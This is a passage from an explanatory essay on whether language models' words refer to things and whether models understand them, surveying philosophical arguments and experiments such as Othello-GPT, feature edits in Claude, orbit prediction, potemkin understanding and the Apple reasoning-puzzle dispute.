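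These matches make the Rome and Italy reinterpretation less of a threat. Søgaard points out that the distances between vectors are fixed, so only some pairings of words with things will preserve them. He also cites evidence that models use these distances when they draw inferences and perform better when the match is closer, which suggests that the match is not accidental. But a picture is also a representation, and so is a vector for a French word. Lining up a Chinese dictionary with a German one shows that they have a similar structure, but Harnad would still ask what either of them is about. Søgaard partly concedes this by calling the result "weak" referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world. In this weak sense, the model's "Paris" corresponds to other representations of Paris, and showing that it refers to the city itself requires a further argument.

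### Reference inherited from speakers

Many philosophers think that reference depends on facts outside a speaker's head, a view known as externalism. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply it to language models. In a version of their example retold by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that theorem, but it is still about Peano. Although her only belief about him is wrong and she could not pick him out in a photograph, she refers to him because she got the name from people who use it for him.

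Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words the way people do. Its training text contains "Paris" as used by people who were talking about Paris, and the name's history fixes what it refers to. On this view, if the model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence is about the city and is true. "Paris is the capital of Belgium" would be a false statement about the same city. This fits how people ordinarily talk about a model's errors, since a sentence has to mean something to be false.

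People don't inherit a name's reference automatically. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, noted that someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. According to Kripke, the hearer must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since most people could not describe it if asked. They admit that they see no clear argument for or against the view that models can have this intention.

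Søgaard objects that the theory would count too many models as referring. A failed model might learn only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. It would still have had contact with the same text as a successful model, so it would have the same claim to refer to Paris. Defenders could require that a model's use of a word depend on how people used it, which would exclude the failed model because it has learned nothing about "Paris". But reference would then depend on what the model has learned as well as on where its words came from.

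### Feedback, images and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a history of use. They draw on theories of how brain states come to be about things. According to these theories, a brain state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire and can't be mistaken about it. A representation can be mistaken because it has a function that it can fail to perform. For example, evolution kept some neurons in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

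They argue that training, particularly on human feedback, can give a model's internal states a job of this kind. Suppose people rate a model's answers about capitals, and prefer "Paris" to "Lyon" because Paris is the capital of France. Training then strengthens whatever inside the model led to the better answer, and does so because of a fact about France. On this account, when a chatbot trained this way outputs "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence can be about Paris. There is less reason to think so when the same sentence comes from a model fresh from pretraining. But raters can reward only what they can check, so feedback on a subject they don't know may favor answers that merely sound right.

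In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) doubts that feedback matters so much. He argues that it mainly controls a model's output without greatly changing its internal representations, and that earlier GPT models handled meaning in a similar way without it. Søgaard imagines a pretrained model already so good at dialogue that further training leaves every weight unchanged. On the "chatbots only" view, the model does not refer to anything before this training, but the identical model does afterwards. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people then copied both files across the internet, some copies would refer to Paris while others with the same weights would not.

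This objection need not trouble an externalist. If reference depends on history, identical things with different histories can refer to different things, just as a banknote and a perfect forgery differ only in where they came from. Søgaard's position includes external causes, so he has to accept something similar, since two identical models could arise from communities that use "Peano" for different men. Schüle's objection is more serious because it concerns what feedback does to a model.

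Others expect images to provide the missing connection, as Harnad's proposal would suggest. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They imagine future scientists who fit millions of people with an implant that records everything they see, hear and do over a lifetime, then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network links the word "Paris" with the look of the streets and the sound of the traffic, so it has as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. But like a language model, it has only predicted the next item in data that people produced through their own interactions with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

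The same reasoning makes it unclear whether acting in the world would help. A robot walking through Paris receives only signals from its sensors, just as a visitor's brain receives only signals from the eyes and ears. If signals can't connect a system to a city, then people have no connection to it either. Action could still matter because the robot can learn from mistakes, such as a wrong turn. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this learning would help if it gave the robot's internal states the function of tracking the streets.

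### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts of how a model's words could have meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. They conclude that a language model's outputs are meaningless because it has no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a speaker called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about. They argue that intention also determines which language a speaker is using, because any string of marks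 could belong to infinitely many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in British English and another in Canadian English.

"Paris is the capital of France" can be read in more than one way, because there is also a Paris in Texas and "capital" can also mean money. A person who says the sentence intends the French city and the seat of government. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model intends nothing, there is no fact about which Paris its sentence concerns, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Readers give it a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and compare it to an ant's trail that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader who interprets the output sensibly may still learn something true.

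The second premise is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and they infer that nothing in a model's vectors marks them as standing for words. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the vector a word starts with, which later layers revise to fit the context.

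Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intention also makes the premise hard to defend. They allow for implicit intentions, which speakers need not be able to put into words, so that speakers don't have to think about conventions whenever they talk. Sita has such an intention if an internal representation that stands for bats explains why she says "bat". When she gives someone directions on the New York subway, her representations of the stations explain her answer. They say that a model has only records of which tokens tend to follow which. But if researchers could show that a model has internal states that correspond to places, and that these states produce its answers about those places, the model would come close to meeting the paper's conditions. Researchers would have to run experiments to find out whether such states exist, because they can't tell from a description of how developers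 train models.

They also consider whether a model's output could keep the meaning of its training text, as a photocopy of *Silent Spring* keeps Rachel Carson's. In reply, they imagine a language with the same sentences as English, in the same proportions, but with very different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models do not respond to meaning. This is a good argument against the view that meaning is entirely inside the model. But someone who thinks that models inherit reference can agree that the weights would be the same and add that the words would mean whatever speakers of the imaginary language meant by them. A model outputs "Paris" because of how millions of people have used the word, whereas the ant's trail resembles English by coincidence.

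### Borrowing human meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. People connected the word "Paris" to the city when they visited it, drew maps of it and argued about its politics. Their texts contain patterns that reflect this connection, and a model can use those patterns without any connection of its own. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model has learned that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that it is. When the model outputs "Paris is the capital of France", the reader turns the sentence into a claim about France.

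They describe this with a comparison of two sets. For a person in a given situation *h*, *P*human(*h*) is the set of statements that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*AI(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound when

*P*AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*human(*h*),

which means that the model's output adds nothing that the sources do not support. "Paris is the capital of France" passes this test, and "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" fails it. An abstention always passes, because it contributes no statements and the empty set is part of every set. The formula does not show that a model lacks meaning, though. A printed table of capitals passes it too, and so does a geography teacher. The case against meaning rests on a different part of their analysis, in which people have a direct link to the world through experience and models have none.

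Floridi and colleagues agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's success with "Paris" depends on the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen think this dependence gives the model's word its reference, while Floridi and colleagues reply that "inheritance is not possession". But most people also inherit most of the names they use. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, and a child in Peru can learn from a schoolbook that Paris is the capital of France. Floridi and colleagues accept such testimony as a source of grounding for people, so they need some further difference to deny it to models. One is that the child has learned other words by seeing and handling things, so only part of her vocabulary is inherited. They also stress that people take responsibility for what they assert and can give reasons for it, which they think a model cannot do. These differences may matter a great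 deal to whether a model understands what it says, but it is less clear that they prevent its words from referring.

### Combining the sources

Søgaard's sixth position allows different words to get their meaning in different ways. He thinks colour words most naturally get their meaning from internal structure, since each colour has its place among the others, while proper names more naturally get their reference from chains of speakers. On this view, "Paris" in the model's sentence can refer to the city because generations of people have called it that, while the meaning of "capital" can depend more on how the model relates capitals to countries and governments.

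He argues that neither internal structure nor external causes are enough alone to give a model's words meaning. Two models might learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door", starting from different random weights. One learns to associate "slams" with "door", the other "Benny" with "door". Both have the same external history, but the first seems to have understood the sentence better, so something internal must count. He also thinks it is an open question whether word patterns alone can teach a model the special role of words such as "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on the speaker and place. He therefore leaves room for external causes, though he concedes that the reasons for preferring them to internal structure are not strong.

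If Søgaard is right, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has produced a true sentence about Paris, but that would not show that the model understands the sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that models can refer, but they explicitly say they are not claiming that models know what their words mean or have any idea of truth. Lucy's case shows that a speaker can refer to something without understanding much about it, since she refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

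## What models represent internally about the world

Researchers can test Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model holds only records of which tokens tend to follow which. They can read every number a network computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and let the computation continue.

### Probes and interventions

Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for a token. Unlike the weights, they change from one sentence to the next, so they must contain whatever the model represents about a particular sentence.

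A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner explain the method with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the activations carry information about the subject's number, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they have labelled singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe also labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry that information.

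A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A passer-by can tell the time from a flagpole's shadow, but the shadow has no effect on the flagpole. A probe may also have learned something other than what its makers intended. Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements, perhaps because they had learned to detect a kind of simple, positive sentence common on Wikipedia.

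An intervention tests whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation and check whether the output changes to match. In one experiment, erasing the information about grammatical number made a model worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Interventions can also help to show that an internal state is about something. For that, it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations at that point, and pushing them towards "singular" changes the verb to "is", the mistake probably came from a false internal record of the subject's number. Millière and Buckner caution that calling the record false already assumes some theory of what its function is to track, such as the one Coelho Mollo and Millière base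 on training.

### Othello-GPT

It is easier to say what a complete internal model of the world would contain for a board game than for a newspaper article, because anyone who knows the game's rules can work out the exact position after every move. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello, which two players play with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip several times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly give the colour of the disc on any square.

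Researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The researchers did not give it the rules or any description of the board, such as that C4 lies next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller collection of championship games.

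On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version's error rate was 5.17%. To test whether memorization could explain the result, the researchers trained a network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add them up, always mislabelled more than 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% they mislabelled on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, itself a tiny neural network, mislabelled only 1.7% at the seventh of the eight layers. The same kind of probe mislabelled about 26% of squares on the untrained network, so the trained network, rather than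 the probe, must have done most of the computation that turns the moves into a board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and showed that linear probes could read the board when the labels depended on whose turn it was, rather than being fixed as black and white. The first linear probes had failed because they used the fixed labels, so a probe's failure to find a representation is only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

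Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they ran the network up to a middle layer and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information and tend to restore the original disc. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal if E6 were black.

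They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that cannot, and counted as errors any illegal moves among the top predictions and any legal moves missing from them. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. The edits reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The results on the impossible boards are more striking because no game in the training data could have led to those positions.

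In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. The features were also very similar across models, so the original result was not specific to one network.

Millière and Buckner think Othello-GPT has a world model in a minimal sense, because its internal states mirror the structure of something outside it and its success depends on that match. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. Its legal moves depend entirely on the board and whose turn it is, whereas ordinary text depends on many things that it only partly describes.

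### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for internal steps in Anthropic's commercial chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

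A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They then traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut that operated alongside these two steps.

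The substitute imitates the original imperfectly, so they tested the result on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it gave an answer that was not a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features that stood for California. When they swapped these for the Texas features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so a memorized sentence about Dallas cannot explain the new answer.

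This shows that the model can recall a fact in two steps, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

### Words that the model does not output

A larger study from Anthropic gives an idea of how often such edits work. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool that translates activations into words that the model is inclined to produce, either immediately or later. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate

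*J* = E[∂*h*final / ∂*h*],

where *h* is the list of activations at that layer and *h*final the list at the last layer. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second, and E is an average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, and then converting the result to tokens as the last layer would, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to produce a word from what happens to follow in one particular text.

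The tool found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 prompts that require two steps, the answer matching the swapped-in concept became the top-ranked answer on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

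These swaps might have worked only because the pattern for "ant" already contained a trace of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers compared them with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8".

They also tested whether the model uses the same internal representation to answer different questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such trials, which also covered months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the tool may not suit the form in which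 the model represents them, as happened with the first linear probes in Othello-GPT.

Another experiment shows that a model does not always use a label that can be read inside it. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced the internal label "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The tool could read "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, yet the model relied on that label only to name the language and answer questions about it. It must have continued the passage using information about Spanish that it held in some other form.

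The researchers then removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. Success on those tasks is therefore little evidence that a model uses these representations.

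Gurnee and colleagues describe the tool as approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic makes the models it studied, so outside checks are valuable. It published the study with *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

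### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later found a law of gravitation that explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

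They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. For solar systems it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They supplied 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system. If the network already worked with masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough, because the force is a simple function of them. But its predicted forces were poor.

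In a larger version of the test, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the forces the network predicted in five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well. The same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions, so it was capable of finding the law.

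The network had learned from data that obeyed a law of gravitation, but it had no such law that it could apply to a new task. Kepler also predicted orbits without a law of gravitation. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network trained on paths gains little accuracy by representing that mass. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the cause of the failure as still unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network of a different design that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its makers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict accurately without learning a general law, but it doesn't show that networks are unable to represent one.

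### Legal moves without the whole board

Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello with a test based on how a network learns a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a small number of labelled games. Then they looked at how it labelled other games, and repeated this with new random labels. Two games can reach the same board through different moves. If the network treats a game as a position on a board, it should give those two games the same label. It should not consistently do so for games that lead to different boards. Two scores measure this:

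*R* = P(same label | same board)

*D* = 1 − P(same label | different boards).

Both scores are needed because a network that gave every game the same label would get a perfect *R* of 1 but a *D* of 0.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on *R*, which measures how well a network gives the same board the same label, and 0.624 on *D*, which measures how well it tells different boards apart. A transformer that started the labelling task with random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, learning Othello had not helped the transformer label games by their boards. Four other kinds of network improved on *R* after learning Othello but got worse on *D*.

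The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. Different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict a legal move gains nothing by telling them apart. A network trained to output the board itself often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one.

They found a similar weakness in a much simpler world, where an imaginary walker on a line of up to five positions steps left, steps right or stays put. All the networks always predicted legal steps on the five-position line. But as the line got longer, the networks became worse at learning new tasks that depended on the walker's position.

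These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who edited one square at a time and checked which moves the network predicted, but did not test whether it could use the board for anything else. Even their best probe, with an error rate of 1.7% per square, got about one square wrong per board on average. Millière and Buckner report further work suggesting that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that usually produce the right result when combined. Some of these rules could track particular squares well enough for the edits to work, even if the rules together do not form a consistent representation of the game.

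### What an incomplete model means for the dispute

The Texas and spider edits are evidence against the claim that a model stores only which tokens follow which. Claude's answer "Austin" depended on an internal state for Texas, and changing that state changed the answer to match. In much the same way, the subway directions in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example depend on the speaker's representations of the stations.

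Critics can reply that the edits show only an inferential role, which is how the internal state for Texas affects other states and the output. The edits don't show that this state stands for Texas itself. Searle's man could make the same edit by hand without learning what the symbols mean. The objection also applies to the Othello experiment, because the random games had no physical board for the network's states to refer to, only a program that generated legal moves.

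People who argue that models understand what they say cannot infer from good answers that a model has a coherent picture of its subject, because the orbit network's predictions were nearly perfect and its forces were nonsense. This is a particular problem for anyone who thinks that a model's words refer to things because its internal structure matches the structure of the world. If the match is good only where it helps to predict the next token, they have to say how close it must be and what the words refer to, if anything, where the match is poor.

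A model with gaps of this kind may still understand some things. Kepler had no law of gravitation, but he knew what the word "planet" meant, and many people who give reliable directions would draw a poor map of their own city. The orbit experiment is evidence about whether a network understands mechanics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot understands the word "gravity", because the network in the experiment had never processed a sentence.

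Millière and Buckner see no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to find a good one. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, which some defenders may want to make, that models reason about the world by trying out possibilities internally. Language models do show a limited form of planning when they write verse, though this is very different from working out what would happen if a bridge lost one of its supports. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude had the rhyme "fight" ready before it began the second line of a couplet. When they replaced it with "light", the model also changed the word before it, writing "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

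## Tests of understanding from a model's answers

Most people never see a model's activations, so they judge whether a chatbot understands something by asking it questions, as a teacher does with a pupil. This works well with people, even though an exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions the examiner could have asked.

### Why exams work for people

People who misunderstand a concept usually misunderstand it in one of a few ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define the haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A teacher who hears the right definition can therefore be fairly confident that the pupil will also write and recognize haikus correctly.

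They also put the idea formally. Let *X* be the set of strings that have to do with a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. One interpretation, *c*, is correct, and *F*human is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings, *S*, for which this holds:

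if *f* ∈ *F*human and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who handles every string in *S* correctly must understand the whole concept, but a model that handles them correctly might still go wrong elsewhere if it can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that were only façades. They argue that exams designed for people are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. A weaker condition is enough, which is that models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people also do.

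Even when this condition fails, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on more questions of the same kind. But it may be unable to use the concept for anything else.

How much this matters depends on whether understanding consists of what a system can do or what goes on inside it, the choice that Chen and colleagues illustrated with LOOK-UP and EQUATION. A model that can define a haiku but not write one lacks part of the understanding if understanding is an ability. If understanding depends on what goes on inside the model, the failed haiku is only evidence about those internal workings. No exam result affects Searle's argument, because he already assumes that the machine's answers are perfect.

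### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

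The models did three kinds of task. In the first, they judged whether something was an example of the concept. For the biases, the examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists decided which posts showed which bias. In the second, the models wrote an example under constraints, such as a theme and a word to include. In the third, they edited an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

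| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Model with the fewest | Model with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 27.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 23.5% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Writing examples | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

The paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for judging examples, which corresponds to an error rate of about 27.5%, not 55%. The researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that blind guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1.

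In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write text in that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme, and when asked about the result, it recognized that they did not. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize the mistake would be unlikely to make it.

A single definition may be too easy a test, since most teachers would also want to see a pupil use the concept a few times. The researchers therefore simulated a stricter exam, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 90% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only about 35% of the time.

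### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether each of its items was a real example. Overall, the model's verdict contradicted its earlier answer in about 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and only 1.5% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

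These contradictions are also a problem for the formal definition, which describes a model's understanding as a single function *f* that gives each string one classification. If GPT-4o produces a pair of words as an example of a slant rhyme and later classifies the same pair as not a slant rhyme, there may be no single *f* to compare with the correct interpretation.

In a second automatic test, the researchers started with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model then wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered "third cousins". That is correct, because the closest ancestors they share are the brothers' parents, one generation further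 back. But Claude then graded this answer as wrong.

The grades disagreed with what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't detect cases where a model approves its own wrong answers. The figure may still be too high. The model had deliberately altered some of the answers to contain a subtle error. If an altered answer was still correct and the model graded it as correct, this would count as a misunderstanding, although the model had failed only to introduce an error. This might help explain why o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself in the first test, did so about 33% of the time in the second.

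### People misapply definitions too

Students often recite a definition and then get the exercise wrong. Many people who can explain the sunk cost fallacy will still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. If people who define a concept correctly also misuse it a quarter of the time, the failure found in models is not unique to them.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard for people, but they did not test people on them. They chose illustrative examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme example is convincing, but it does not show how many of the other errors are of the same kind.

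Some of the answers marked wrong probably were not wrong. The models did worst at judging examples of psychological biases, where individual models got between 31% and 41% wrong. Three psychologists labelled each post for each bias, and the majority label counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with an expert who was outvoted. In game theory, where the right answer can be calculated, individual models got between 9% and about 27% wrong.

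One game theory task asked models to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A person could understand Pareto optimality and still need several attempts to build such a table. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory writing task that counted. Millière and Buckner point out that a failure may come from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure.

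The objection explains slips in a complicated table better than it explains GPT-4o's rhymes. People also tend to follow the rules of language better than they can state them. A native English speaker will write "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball" without being able to state the rule. The models in this experiment could state a rule much more reliably than they could follow it.

### Puzzles with no solution

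*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) kept the task the same and made it longer, whereas the potemkin experiment compared different uses of one concept. It tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

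Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but began to fail at around eight disks, and with more disks its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way for the other models and puzzles. Each model also wrote fewer intermediate steps as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, though it had plenty of room for more. Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

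Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because the researchers had kept a boat for three people while increasing the number of pairs to six and beyond. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) confirms the error. A boat for four or more people can get any number of pairs across. A boat for *k* people, where *k* is 2 or 3, can get at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, so the limit for a boat for three is five pairs. With six pairs, the correct answer was that the puzzle could not be solved.

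The objection is right that the puzzles were impossible, but Lawsen also claims that models got zero for recognizing this, and he quotes no reply in which a model did so. Shojaee and colleagues discarded replies that were not in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have discarded a reply that only said "this is impossible" instead of marking it wrong. The experiment shows only that its scoring could not give credit for saying that a puzzle was impossible.

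Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus used this to defend Apple's findings. But the rule about the boat does not depend on Lawsen, and the Apple researchers have since removed all the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. In their revised paper, they explain that a larger boat would change the nature of the puzzle, but they do not mention that the removed puzzles had no solution.

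They argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. That is a fair reply about the models they tested, but within months Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two.

Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This puzzle can be solved in 197 crossings by repeating one pattern, in which two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor is then always with the right agent, and a model that has found the pattern only has to continue it. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such pattern works and few sequences of moves succeed. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

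### What a long list of moves can show

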